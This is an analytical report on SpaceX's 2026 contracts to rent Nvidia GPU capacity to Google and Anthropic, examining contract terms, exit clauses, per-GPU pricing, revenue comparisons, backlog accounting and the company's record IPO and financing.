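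## Google signs a week before the listing (5 June 2026)

On 1 June, SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC staff that the company could easily move Anthropic's capacity to other customers if Anthropic left. Four days later, SpaceX signed a second large customer, Google, which agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal gave the lawyers' claim some support by showing that at least one other company wanted GPUs in very large numbers, though these were not the GPUs Anthropic was renting.

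SpaceX disclosed the agreement the same day in what Cape Fear Advisors identified as a free writing prospectus, a supplement that a company can use to give investors new written information after filing its registration statement, provided it files the supplement too. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) and Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that the deal appeared in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but SpaceX filed that amendment on 3 June, two days before it signed the agreement.

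### The terms, clause by clause

Google pays the full fee of $0.92 billion a month from October 2026 through June 2029. Those 33 payments total $30.36 billion, the contract's headline value. Google also pays a reduced fee while SpaceX ramps up capacity through September, but SpaceX did not disclose the amount.

Several reports got the dates or the total wrong. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* (2026) counted 32 months, and Asianet Newsable probably did the same to arrive at $29.4 billion. The figure in The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) is about right, but it is in Singapore dollars. The same article, which came from Bloomberg, has the payments starting in October 2025, eight months before the companies signed, though Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) has the correct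 year. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* (2026) described SpaceX as already collecting the full fees from both customers, but Google's full fee was almost four months away and Anthropic was still in its ramp period.

SpaceX had to give Google access to all the promised GPUs by 30 September. If it missed that date, it had one more month. After that, Google could end the agreement immediately, or keep the GPUs it had and pay in proportion. If SpaceX delivered 88,000 GPUs, 80% of the total, Google would pay $736 million a month. The full fee begins in October, during the grace period, and SpaceX did not say what Google would owe for that month if the delivery was late.

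SpaceX had disclosed no such deadline for Anthropic, whose first GPUs were already running at Colossus. The deadline suggests that at least some of Google's GPUs were not yet in place. Cape Fear Advisors thought the schedule was tight and reasoned that if Anthropic and Grok were already using most of SpaceX's gigawatt, SpaceX would have to install new GPUs for Google and pay for them before the full fee began. SpaceX's record for getting a first cluster running at Colossus II was 91 days. Matching that from the signing would take it to 4 September, 26 days before the deadline, with the grace month still to come. SpaceX may also have started work before it signed. But the record was for a first cluster, which may have been much smaller than 110,000 GPUs.

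SpaceX did not name the site either. Saleem assumed in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic* that it was Colossus, but Anthropic had taken all the capacity there a month earlier. Unless Anthropic gave some back, Google's GPUs had to be at Colossus II or somewhere new.

After 31 December 2026, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. This right begins less than seven months after signing, not a full year after, as some coverage reported. If Google gave notice on 1 January 2027, the agreement would end on 1 April, after six months at the full fee. Google's minimum commitment is therefore about $5.5 billion, or 18% of the headline value, and Google owes it only if SpaceX delivers the GPUs.

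Cape Fear Advisors read the clause that way, and it is the most natural reading. SpaceX's sentence could also mean that the agreement may *end* at any time after 31 December. Google could then give notice in early October and leave at the start of January, making the firm minimum three months' rent, or $2.76 billion. Under either reading, SpaceX had tied Google's exit to a calendar date, which it had not done for Anthropic. The Next Web applied the December date to both contracts, but by SpaceX's June description, Anthropic could give notice from about August.

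*SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Babu, 2026) reports that the two contracts together were worth more than $70 billion if neither ended early. Cape Fear Advisors put the firm part at about $9 billion, based on SpaceX's first description of Anthropic's exit clause. Including the initial three months that SpaceX added on 1 June raises the firm part to as much as $13 billion, still less than a fifth of the total.

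Google, like Anthropic, keeps ownership of its content, AI models and data. But SpaceX did not say how it would stop its own AI staff, whose Grok competes with Google's Gemini models, from seeing what Google ran on its machines.

### Why Google rented from a competitor

Google is an unlikely customer for rented GPUs. The Next Web cited estimates that Google is the largest owner of AI computing capacity, largely because of its tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips it designs. As of June, it planned more than $180 billion in capital expenditure for 2026 and expected that figure to "significantly increase" in 2027. Its parent company, Alphabet, had recently announced an $80 billion share sale to help pay for the spending.

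A Google Cloud spokesperson said the "short-term" agreement would provide "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, where demand had been even higher than Google expected. Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* describes Gemini Enterprise as an AI subscription for large businesses. Google calls it an agent platform, which customers use to run AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. A single task can require many calls to a model, so a customer's computing needs can grow much faster than the number of people using the service.

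Alphabet's accounts make the shortage believable. Google Cloud's backlog, meaning contracted work not yet recorded as revenue, nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. Google was therefore signing contracts much faster than anyone can build data centers. The backlog does not measure how short of GPUs Google was in June, because much of the work may be for later years.

Google could not close the gap quickly by spending more. A new data center can take about two years to build, so much of Google's $180 billion budget would do little for customers in the autumn of 2026. SpaceX's full fee is about $11 billion a year, or 6% of that budget. Paying a high price could make sense if Google would otherwise have to turn away large businesses, which might then sign long contracts with a competitor.

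Google did not explain why it chose Nvidia GPUs when it has its own chips, but it probably took what was available. Google Cloud already rents out Nvidia GPUs alongside its TPUs, so it had the software and staff to use them. It could run Gemini on the new GPUs, or move its customers' work there to free up capacity in its own data centers.

On the day the agreement was announced, Google called it a short-term bridge. That description fits the exit clause much better than the end date in the middle of 2029, because Google could rely on the GPUs for the first six months and then decide each month whether it still needed them. This should have made investors cautious about the $30 billion. So far, though, Google seems to want more capacity. Reuters' *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX* (2026) appeared on 28 November, almost two months after the full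 fee was due to begin. Musk has an obvious motive for saying this, and Google's interest doesn't commit it to renting more, but it would be odd for him to make the claim about a customer that was preparing to leave in January.

### Google's earlier ties to SpaceX

The Dallas Express notes that Google has been an investor in SpaceX since 2015. In January of that year, Google and the fund manager Fidelity together invested $1 billion for just under 10% of the company. Google held 6.11% at the end of 2025. Bloomberg calculated that SpaceX's merger with xAI then reduced Google's share to roughly 5%.

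The Next Web expected the stake to be worth more than $100 billion after the listing, which matches 6.11% of the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking. With the merger taken into account, the stake would be worth about $86 billion. It would still be one of Google's most successful investments.

The companies had also worked together on cloud computing. In 2021, SpaceX agreed to put Starlink ground stations, the antennas that connect its satellites to the internet, at Google's data centers. Under the 2026 agreement, SpaceX owns and runs the machines, and Google pays to use them. Some coverage reversed these roles, possibly because Google was the host in the 2021 arrangement.

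A person familiar with the talks said in May that Google and SpaceX had also discussed using SpaceX's rockets to launch test hardware for Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for data centers in orbit. Google had said it was considering other launch companies too. SpaceX wants to build its own orbital data centers, so it would be launching equipment for a competitor, just as it was now renting GPUs to one.

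Google's stake gave it a reason to want the share offering to succeed, and signing a second famous customer a week before trading began could help. Google's SpaceX shares would gain $5.5 billion, the amount it had committed, if SpaceX's value rose by about $113 billion, or 6%, and a well-publicized contract could conceivably cause such a rise. But Google was also getting GPUs it had a documented need for, and neither company has disclosed anything to suggest that the stake affected the price. The stake is still a reason to be a little careful about treating $920 million as the price a customer without one would have paid.

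### The price per GPU

Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) gives each contract's monthly fee and number of GPUs, and the first two rows of the table show the fee divided by the number of GPUs. The hourly prices assume the customer pays for all 730 hours in a month.

The other two rows apply the same calculation to the May estimates from Mirae Asset Securities and New Street Research, which covered only Colossus. Mirae started from hourly rental prices, so its figures are the better guide to market rates in mid-2026, at least for a site with mostly older chips.

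| Contract or estimate | GPUs | Monthly fee ($ million) | Per GPU per month | Per GPU per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 110,000 | 920 | $8,360 | $11.50 |
| Anthropic, on its June terms | 325,000 | 1,250 | $3,850 | $5.30 |
| Mirae's estimate for Colossus | 220,000 | 417–500 | $1,890–$2,270 | $2.60–$3.10 |
| New Street's estimate for Colossus | 220,000 | 250–333 | $1,140–$1,520 | $1.60–$2.10 |

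Differences between chips could account for most of the gap between Google's and Anthropic's prices. Anthropic's $5.30 an hour is an average over the older chips at Colossus and roughly 105,000 others, presumably newer ones at Colossus II. If Anthropic pays Google's price for the 105,000, they cost it about $878 million a month. That leaves $372 million for the GPUs at Colossus, or $2.30 an hour each, which is between the two analysts' estimates. SpaceX may therefore have charged both customers similar prices for similar chips, with Google renting only new ones.

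The calculation shows only that this explanation is possible. Mirae thought that about 20,000 of the GPUs at Colossus were also GB200s. If Anthropic paid Google's price for those, the remaining 200,000 would rent for only $1.40 an hour each, less than either analyst's estimate. Anthropic might have got such a low price by taking a whole site that SpaceX found awkward to use, or Google may be paying more than Anthropic for the same kind of chip.

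SpaceX had some reason to charge Google more per GPU. By June, it had already rented out Colossus and part of Colossus II, so to supply Google it had to give up GPUs it could use for Grok or install new ones by a deadline. Anthropic was also renting about three times as many GPUs, and large customers usually get a discount. The length of the commitment explains little of the difference, since each customer had promised only about six months' rent. The month between the two signings probably doesn't matter much on its own either, unless market prices were rising extremely fast.

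The price per GPU also includes other equipment. Google's fee covers ordinary processors, memory and "other related components", while Anthropic's covers processors, storage and networking. Google may have asked for more of this equipment, because AI agents often run conventional software between calls to a model, but extra processors and memory could hardly account for most of the price gap. The gap is more than $6 an hour per GPU, which exceeds Anthropic's entire hourly fee per GPU.

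A difference in counting could matter more, because a GB200 is a module that combines two GPUs with one processor. If SpaceX counted modules for Google and individual GPUs for Anthropic, Google's price would fall to about $5.70 an hour per GPU and the gap would almost disappear. This is unlikely, because SpaceX wrote "GPUs" in both cases.

SpaceX did not name the chips, so outside figures for their power draw differed. Bloomberg estimated well over 100 megawatts by assuming H200s, while Cape Fear Advisors assumed about 200 megawatts. The chip model also affects whether Google got a good price, because a newer GPU can do several times as much work in an hour as an older one. Even if Google is paying twice as much per GPU as Anthropic, it could be paying less for each answer it gives a customer.

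As with Anthropic, SpaceX did not disclose who pays for electricity or what it owes the customer for downtime. How long it can charge $11.50 an hour depends on why Google agreed to that price. If Google is mainly paying for better chips, SpaceX could probably rent them to someone else at a similar price. If Google is mainly paying to get capacity quickly, the price may not last beyond the shortage, and from January 2027 Google can threaten to give notice unless SpaceX lowers it.

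## The comparison with 2025 revenue, checked (June 2026)

Once Google's fee was public, reporters added it to Anthropic's and multiplied by twelve to get an annual total. On 7 June, Morales (2026) reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* that SpaceX's projected annual data-center revenue would exceed its combined 2025 revenue from Starlink, launch services and AI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*, published in the week before the listing, put the total at $26 billion a year.

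The arithmetic is correct. Twelve months of fees from Google and Anthropic total $26.04 billion, 39% more than the $18.67 billion of revenue SpaceX reported for 2025. The comparison doesn't double-count any revenue, because the AI segment's 2025 revenue included no rent for computing capacity.

The $26 billion is a run rate, and IBTimes UK's headline wrongly states that Google and Anthropic already pay $2.17 billion every month. Fortune was more careful in July, writing that the contracts "could generate about $26 billion" a year.

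Anthropic's fee is $15 billion a year, or 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and Google's is $11 billion, or 59%. If either company left and SpaceX could not find another tenant, the rentals would no longer exceed 2025 revenue.

### What the run rate implies

Adding $26.04 billion of rent to an unchanged 2025 business gives total revenue of $44.7 billion, of which the rentals would be 58%. *SpaceX's IPO* (Kong, 2026), an analysis for the technology research firm ABI Research, reports that Connectivity, the segment that holds Starlink, supplied 61% of revenue in 2025. With the rentals added, Connectivity's share would fall to 25% and the Space segment's from 22% to 9%, while X, Grok and the rest of the existing AI business would supply 7%. By revenue, SpaceX would then be mainly a neocloud, a company that rents out AI computing capacity.

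Under the June terms, the first twelve months in which both customers would pay the full fee run from October 2026 to September 2027. The calculation compares the fees for those months with SpaceX's 2025 revenue, which ignores any change in the rest of the company's business in between.

Kong gives Connectivity's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $3,257 million, an annual rate of $13.0 billion, which is 14% above the 2025 level. If SpaceX's whole existing business grew by 14%, the rentals would supply 55% of total revenue rather than 58%. The existing business would have to grow by 39% for the rentals to fall below half.

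It came close to doing that within months. According to The Primer Desk's (2026) analysis of SpaceX's filings, the company had about $6.2 billion of second-quarter revenue besides the new rentals, or nearly $25 billion at an annual rate. At that rate, everything else SpaceX sold would bring in about as much as the full rental fees. That is remarkable for contracts a few weeks old, but well short of 39% more. A single strong quarter may overstate what the existing business earns in a year, so the rentals' true share of revenue is probably between 51% and 58%. By late November, Udinmwen (2026) was reporting in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX made more than half its money from renting out computing.

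### Three other measures of the same contracts

As of June, SpaceX could expect to earn $10.26 billion in rent in 2026, plus whatever Anthropic and Google paid during their ramp periods. From July to December, Anthropic would pay six full monthly fees, or $7.5 billion, and Google would pay three, or $2.76 billion.

The undisclosed ramp fees must be lower than the full fees. That caps them at $2.5 billion for Anthropic's two-month ramp and about $3.6 billion for Google's, which runs from the signing to the end of September. Even at those caps, the contracts would bring in less than $16.5 billion in 2026. The rentals therefore could not exceed 2025 revenue in 2026, the year the claim appeared, and 2027 is the first calendar year in which they could.

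Cape Fear Advisors expected even less for 2026. In July it wrote that Anthropic's payments would probably reach the full $1.25 billion only around October, once SpaceX had finished building more capacity. That would take up to $3.75 billion off the 2026 figure. SpaceX's wording does not support this, because it limits Anthropic's reduced fee to May and June.

A more cautious figure is the firm minimum, about $10.5 billion plus ramp fees, which the customers would owe if each contract ended as early as its exit clause allows. Anthropic could leave by early November 2026, after four months at the full fee, and would owe $5 billion. Google could leave by the end of March 2027, after six months, and would owe $5.52 billion.

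Google's full fee starts in October and Anthropic could leave at the beginning of November, so October 2026 was the only one of the twelve months for which both customers had committed to the full fees, the $2.17 billion a month behind the claim. Even that month depended on SpaceX delivering Google's GPUs. If SpaceX delivered none and Google left, only Anthropic's $5 billion and the ramp fees would remain.

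Cape Fear Advisors argued that the customers had committed only to the ramp months, "the period the filings decline to price". Under SpaceX's first description of the exit clause, Anthropic had committed to little more than May, June and July, so the claim was mostly true of Anthropic until the amendment of 1 June. It was never true of Google, whose committed period includes six months at a published price.

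In *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, a column for The Information, Campbell thought SpaceX should have disclosed from the start that it had 180 days of guaranteed revenue. The omission hurt SpaceX as well as investors, because anyone relying on the first S-1 would have underestimated the guaranteed revenue.

The largest figure is the combined headline value of the two contracts. Anthropic's 35 full payments and Google's 33 total $74.1 billion. Counting Anthropic's two ramp months at full price raises that to $76.6 billion, and Google's ramp fees would add a little more. Commentators usually round the total to $75 billion.

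The contracts' headline value covers about three years, so it can't be compared directly with a single year's revenue. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, had doubled his forecast of SpaceX's annual AI revenue in ten years' time, from $80 billion to $160 billion. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the two contracts seemed to supply close to half of this target, but the comparable figure is their annual run rate of about $26 billion, or about 16% of the target. Cape Fear's stronger objection is that Damodaran's target was for AI products and services sold to businesses at an operating margin of 25%, whereas Anthropic and Google are renting machines. Even a full $26 billion of rent would be weak evidence that SpaceX could sell AI products on that scale.

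| Measure, on the June terms | Amount ($ billion) | As a share of 2025 revenue | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual run rate | 26.0 | 139% | What would SpaceX earn in a year with both customers paying the full fee throughout? |
| Revenue in calendar 2026 | 10.3 plus ramp fees | 55% plus ramp fees | How much would the contracts add to SpaceX's 2026 accounts if both continued? |
| Firm minimum | 10.5 plus ramp fees | 56% plus ramp fees | How much would the customers owe if both contracts ended as early as possible? |
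| Headline contract value | 74–77 | About four times, over three years | How much would the customers pay if both contracts ran to mid-2029? |

The 2026 figure and the firm minimum are close only by coincidence. The 2026 figure includes $2.5 billion from Anthropic for November and December, which was not firm. The firm minimum excludes that amount but includes $2.76 billion from Google for the first three months of 2027.

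### How a monthly fee becomes revenue

SpaceX records revenue as it supplies the service, not when it signs the contract. It should therefore recognize about $1.25 billion for each month in which Anthropic has its full capacity, regardless of when Anthropic pays. If a customer pays in advance, SpaceX records the payment as deferred revenue, a liability on its balance sheet, until it supplies the computing.

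Revenue in the ramp months is harder to predict. If SpaceX charges less because fewer GPUs are running, its revenue should roughly match the amounts it bills. If part of the reduction is an introductory discount, accounting rules may require SpaceX to spread the discount over the firm period. That would move some revenue from later months into earlier ones without changing the total.

SpaceX defines contracted sales, or backlog, as the value of its contracts for "the non-cancellable, enforceable period", according to The Primer Desk. A customer that can cancel without penalty has not committed to the later months, so backlog leaves out most of what that customer might pay, although investors often read backlog as a forecast.

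If Anthropic and Google had signed the same contracts with no right to leave early, SpaceX could have added more than $74 billion to its backlog at once. With the exit clauses, it can count only the fees for the initial periods and the notice periods that follow them. Once both initial periods are over, the committed amount stays at about 90 days of fees, or $6.5 billion, because each month that passes without notice adds another month of committed fees. It would still be about $6.5 billion in 2028 if both customers had stayed and planned to continue, so a small backlog from these contracts does not indicate that the customers are leaving.

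SpaceX's later figures fit this account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX's total backlog for rockets, satellites and AI was $47.5 billion at the end of June, less than two thirds of the headline value of the two rental contracts alone. SpaceX put contracted sales from the cloud services agreements it signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion, which is $3.6 billion more than the firm minimum before ramp fees. The ramp fees could plausibly make up the difference, though the total may also include smaller contracts.

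An article republished by the bond-data service Cbonds pointed out that $14.1 billion was nearly twice SpaceX's revenue for the quarter. This comparison has a similar flaw to the one made in June, because it measures payments due over most of a year against three months of revenue.

### How far to trust the run rate

The best argument for the run rate is the one SpaceX's lawyers gave the SEC staff, that other customers would take the GPUs if Google and Anthropic left. If computing remains scarce, SpaceX would lose little more from a 90-day exit than the time it takes to sign a replacement, and it may even gain by charging the next customer more. Google agreed to pay much more per GPU than Anthropic only a month after Anthropic signed, which supports this view.

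Kong read the Anthropic deal as validating xAI as an infrastructure provider and bringing in money from a site poorly suited to xAI's own training. Fortune stressed in July that the revenue was immediate and came from infrastructure SpaceX had already built, while orbital data centers and a Mars colony were probably years away. Fortune's description fits Anthropic's contract better than Google's, since at least some of Google's GPUs were probably not yet in place.

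SpaceX could also draw new tenants from a large market. Fortune (2026) argued in May that AI developers were paying Amazon, Microsoft and Google margins of more than 30% for cloud computing, and that SpaceX could collect such margins by renting out its own machines. The investor Gene Munster estimated an 80% chance that the Anthropic deal would last two years. On that estimate, SpaceX would probably receive most of the full-rate fees for 2027.

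Cape Fear Advisors took the opposite view, calling the headline value a ceiling and describing SpaceX as having "a long asset against short, cancellable demand". The customers have promised only months of payments for GPUs that will last for years. The Primer Desk made a similar argument about SpaceX's own payment commitments. At the end of June, SpaceX had $22.2 billion of non-cancellable payments due in 2027, mostly for AI infrastructure and computing capacity from other companies. A full year of rent would cover that sum, but SpaceX would still owe it if the customers cancelled.

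A glut of computing capacity would give both customers a reason to use their exit clauses at about the same time, which makes the two clauses together riskier for SpaceX than either would be alone.

The run rate could fall even if both customers stay. Rents for a given chip tend to decline as newer chips do more work for the same electricity, and either customer could use its exit clause to negotiate a lower price. If both fees fell by 28%, the run rate would equal SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

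The run rate exceeds 2025 revenue by $7.4 billion, about six months of Anthropic's fee or eight months of Google's. If Anthropic left and its GPUs sat unused for six months, rental revenue for that year would fall slightly short of 2025 revenue, even if SpaceX then found a tenant at the same price.

A lower price would reduce revenue less than an empty site would, provided Google stayed. In May, Mirae Asset Securities' estimate for Colossus worked out to $2.60 to $3.10 an hour per GPU. If SpaceX rented out all 325,000 of Anthropic's GPUs at those prices, it would earn $7.4 billion to $8.8 billion a year from them. Google's $11 billion would bring the total to $18.4 billion to $19.9 billion, close to 2025 revenue. These prices are fairly pessimistic, because Mirae's estimate is for a site with mostly older chips and roughly 105,000 of Anthropic's GPUs are presumably newer. But the calculation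 also assumes that Google's price stays at $11.50 an hour, which is much higher and could fall further.

The run rate was a reasonable estimate of what SpaceX could earn in 2027 if the shortage continued, but a poor estimate for 2026. Multiplying it by three to value the contracts through 2029 required more confidence about GPU prices than anyone had good grounds for in June.

Skeptics could accept the full $26 billion and still think SpaceX overpriced. Morningstar's *SpaceX earnings*, written after the second-quarter results, kept its fair-value estimate at $62 a share, less than half the $135 investors paid in the offering. Morningstar acknowledged that rental revenue had risen sharply but doubted that it justified SpaceX's spending on AI.

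## The share offering: what the contracts added and what they cost to serve (June 2026)

SpaceX sold about 555.6 million new shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. The buyers received 4.2% of the company. Musk kept 82.4% of the votes, so the new shareholders would have little say in how SpaceX spent their money.

### The price and the first week

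Companies going public usually publish a price range and set the final price after seeing investors' orders. SpaceX instead named a price of $135 a share on 3 June and confirmed it on 11 June in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). It signed its contract with Google between those dates but did not raise the price. SpaceX may already have expected the deal when it chose $135, and the announcement of the deal may have brought in more orders.

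Bloomberg's *SpaceX Seeks $75 Billion in Record IPO to Fund AI, Launch* (2026) gives a market value of almost $1.77 trillion at that price, close to the $1.75 trillion SpaceX had been seeking. That figure includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but keeps only if SpaceX meets certain targets, which for a billion of them include a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Without the restricted shares, the company was worth about $1.59 trillion at the offering price.

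Trading began on Nasdaq on 12 June under the symbol SPCX. The shares opened at $150, reached $176.52 and closed at $160.95, 19% above the offering price, according to The Online Citizen's *SpaceX shares surge 19% in record-breaking $75 billion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That made SpaceX worth more than $2 trillion. More than 500 million shares changed hands that day, almost as many as SpaceX had sold. At the close on 18 June the price was about $185, 37% above the offering price, despite falling 8.3% in two days. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026) put the company's value at $2.4 trillion, the sixth highest in the world.

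The 19% rise in SpaceX's share price is weak evidence of how investors valued the rentals. Investors had already known Anthropic's fee for three weeks and Google's for one, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that optimism about AI had been pushing up the stock market all year.

The banks running the sale used their full option to buy another 83.3 million shares at $135. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the gross proceeds as about $85.7 billion. But 638.9 million shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion, and SpaceX had earlier said it would receive $85.7 billion after fees and expenses. The $85.7 billion is therefore probably the net figure, the amount SpaceX had available to spend.

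### The rentals in the prospectus

SpaceX told investors that its products could compete for $28.5 trillion in sales, which it called the largest "total addressable market" in human history. It attributed 93% of that to AI. The Online Citizen reported that some analysts considered the estimate unrealistic. The table shows how SpaceX divided the total.

| Market | SpaceX's estimate ($ billion) | Share of total |
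|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | 22,700 | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 | 8% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | 760 | 3% |
| Digital advertising | 600 | 2% |
| Connectivity | 1,610 | 6% |
| Space | 370 | 1% |

The Anthropic and Google contracts belong in the AI infrastructure row. They are good evidence that SpaceX can sell in that market, but that market makes up only 8% of the total. Most of the estimate depends on selling AI applications to businesses, where Grok had little revenue. Anthropic's need for 325,000 GPUs suggests that the market for such applications is large and that Anthropic was winning much of it.

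The contracts still helped SpaceX's case. SpaceX was asking investors to pay for more data centers when its AI segment had just lost $6.4 billion in a year and Grok could not fill the ones it had. The contracts let SpaceX argue that building too much for Grok was not very risky, because other companies would rent whatever capacity Grok did not need. That argument is sound as long as computing capacity stays scarce.

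Rentals were a late addition to the plan. SpaceX described them under "Recent Developments" in its offering document. The seven AI growth strategies it listed included advertising on X, designing chips and enlarging its data centers, but not renting out capacity. Elsewhere in the document, SpaceX said it intended to keep offering capacity to outside customers.

SpaceX also warned of "a multi-year investment horizon" before its data centers would produce sustained earnings for the AI segment, even on the adjusted measure that leaves out depreciation and pay in shares. This is odd, because Anthropic's rent alone should have made that measure positive. The segment's adjusted loss was $609 million in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's full fee was $3,750 million a quarter, for GPUs that SpaceX was mostly running already. SpaceX may have kept a sentence written before it had tenants,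 expected spending on Grok to use up the rent, or been unwilling to count on Anthropic staying.

### How much of the valuation the rentals could explain

On the first day of trading, analysts had price targets as high as $190 a share, according to Lipschultz, in *SpaceX shares close 19% higher after historic US$75 billion IPO*. A price target covers the whole company, so we can't tell from it how much value an analyst assigns to the rentals alone, although the size of the contracts puts some limits on that value.

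If both contracts ran to their last month, the customers would pay about $75 billion. Even if serving them cost SpaceX nothing, that would be 4% of the $1.77 trillion valuation, or less than $6 a share. An investor who expected SpaceX to renew the contracts and sign others could reasonably pay more. Valued as a lasting business at ten times their $26 billion annual run rate, the rentals would be worth $260 billion, or 15% of the valuation. That multiple is only an illustration, and it is generous for revenue that the customers could cancel on 90 days' notice.

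At least 85% of the price therefore had to come from other businesses, such as Starlink, Starship, Grok or data centers in orbit. Analysts also disagreed far more about those businesses than they plausibly could about the rentals. The $190 target and Morningstar's August fair value of $62 differ by about $1.7 trillion across the whole company, more than twenty times what the two contracts would bring in by 2029.

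### Valuable machines, weak demand for Grok

In May, before Google signed, analysts at PitchBook, a research firm owned by Morningstar, argued for the rentals. If Grok were SpaceX's lasting advantage, they said in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, Anthropic "would be the last company renting the servers that train it". They concluded that the data centers were commercially valuable whatever models ran on them. Kong, at ABI Research, took a similar view.

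Others, including Ethan Mollick and PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes, read the deal as bad news about Grok. If they are right, SpaceX's AI business starts to look like a neocloud, a company that rents out chips. Its competitors can buy the same chips from Nvidia, so its profits depend heavily on how scarce those chips are. Cape Fear Advisors objected to Damodaran's revenue forecast on similar grounds.

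Both readings can be true. Rivals' payments are strong evidence that the machines were valuable in mid-2026, but they don't show that customers wanted Grok. PitchBook's own analysts partly supported the second reading when they described the rented capacity as dormant and asked whether investors were buying an AI company or "Starlink with a profitable infrastructure side business".

A company with strong products may still rent to a competitor. Google supplies Anthropic with chips while developing Gemini, and does well from both. But Google was short of capacity in June, while SpaceX could spare 325,000 GPUs because Grok had few paying users. The rentals do not show that SpaceX had given up on Grok, nor do they support the case that Grok would succeed.

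SpaceX's better argument that it was not an ordinary neocloud was that it could build faster than the others. It finished the first cluster at Colossus II, with about 110,000 GB200 processors, in 91 days. The second, with 110,000 of the newer GB300s, took 64 days. Each cluster was as large as Google's whole order. A company that can do this repeatedly will have capacity to sell while its competitors are still building, and can charge more for it.

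This advantage may not last, because it is worth most during a shortage. SpaceX's speed at Colossus also probably contributed to the mix of chips that later made the site awkward for training. SpaceX hoped to make its own chips through Terafab, a project with Tesla and Intel, and to put data centers into orbit. Either would set it apart from other neoclouds. But SpaceX and Tesla had not yet settled on any specific Terafab projects, and SpaceX did not expect to launch its first AI satellites before 2028. Anthropic and Google were paying for Nvidia chips on the ground, so their contracts gave investors little reason to value SpaceX for its plans in orbit.

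### AI spending, the bridge loan and the proceeds

SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of its total capital expenditure. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $7.7 billion, or 76% of the total. At that pace, it would reach about $31 billion a year.

SpaceX could not pay for this from its existing business. In the first quarter, its operations generated $1.0 billion in cash, while it spent $10.1 billion on capital expenditure across all segments. At the end of March it had $15.9 billion in cash and $7.8 billion in short-term securities, which would cover the gap for less than three more quarters at the same rate.

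Anthropic's full fee would cover just under half of SpaceX's AI capital expenditure at the first-quarter pace. Adding Google's would bring the total to 84%, before the cost of running the machines.

SpaceX also had debts to refinance. In March 2026 it took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company until it arranges longer-term financing. It used the money mainly to pay off loans and notes that xAI and X had taken on before the merger, including xAI notes that paid 12.5% interest. The bridge loan's interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March, because the merger let SpaceX refinance xAI's debts on its own much stronger credit. The loan was due in September 2027, though SpaceX could extend it to March 2028.

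In the prospectus, SpaceX said it would use the proceeds to expand its AI computing infrastructure, improve its rockets and launch sites, and enlarge its satellite networks. Anything left would go to general corporate purposes. The company did not say how much each would get. The bridge loan's terms also required SpaceX to repay it from the proceeds within six months, which could have taken more than a quarter of the $75 billion.

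On 23 June, eleven days after the listing, SpaceX (2026) announced that it was selling $25 billion of notes to repay the bridge loan in full. This left the share proceeds free for expansion. The notes fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay average interest of about 5.9%, or almost $1.5 billion a year. About five weeks of Anthropic's full fee would cover a year's interest.

The rentals could also help SpaceX borrow more. Its main credit agreement limits its debt, after subtracting most of its cash, to 3.75 times a measure of annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Each $1 billion of such earnings from the rentals would raise the limit by up to $3.75 billion. If the tenants left, the limit would fall while SpaceX still owed the debt.

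### The deleted cost figure

PitchBook's analysts called the data centers a "cash cow" based on a number that SpaceX had removed from its filing. In the first confidential draft of its S-1, SpaceX wrote that the first two clusters at Colossus II, which it then called Macrohard, had "data center construction costs" of $2.7 million per megawatt. It compared this with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million.

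The number is real, but SpaceX removed it before the public filing of 20 May. In a second confidential draft, dated 7 May, SpaceX said only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". It had also cut other precise comparisons from the same passage, including a claim that it had built eight times faster than the benchmark.

SpaceX did not explain the changes. They look like part of a general effort to tone down boasts that a regulator might ask the company to prove. SpaceX also had a commercial reason to hide its costs, since a customer negotiating rent could use them to argue for a lower price. The figure could be correct under either explanation.

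PitchBook's analysts treated $2.7 million per megawatt as the full cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure, but that draft figure must leave out the chips, as the phrase "construction costs" suggests. The two clusters have 220,000 GPUs and draw 430 megawatts. At that rate, they would have cost $1.16 billion, or about $5,300 per GPU, including the building, wiring and cooling. Nvidia's leading AI chips alone cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

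According to SpaceX's accounts, its AI data centers grew from 0.3 to 0.8 gigawatts during 2025, while it spent $12.7 billion on AI capital expenditure. These figures suggest a total cost of about $25 million per megawatt added, more than nine times the draft figure. SpaceX rounds its capacity to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the result could be anywhere from $21 million to $32 million.

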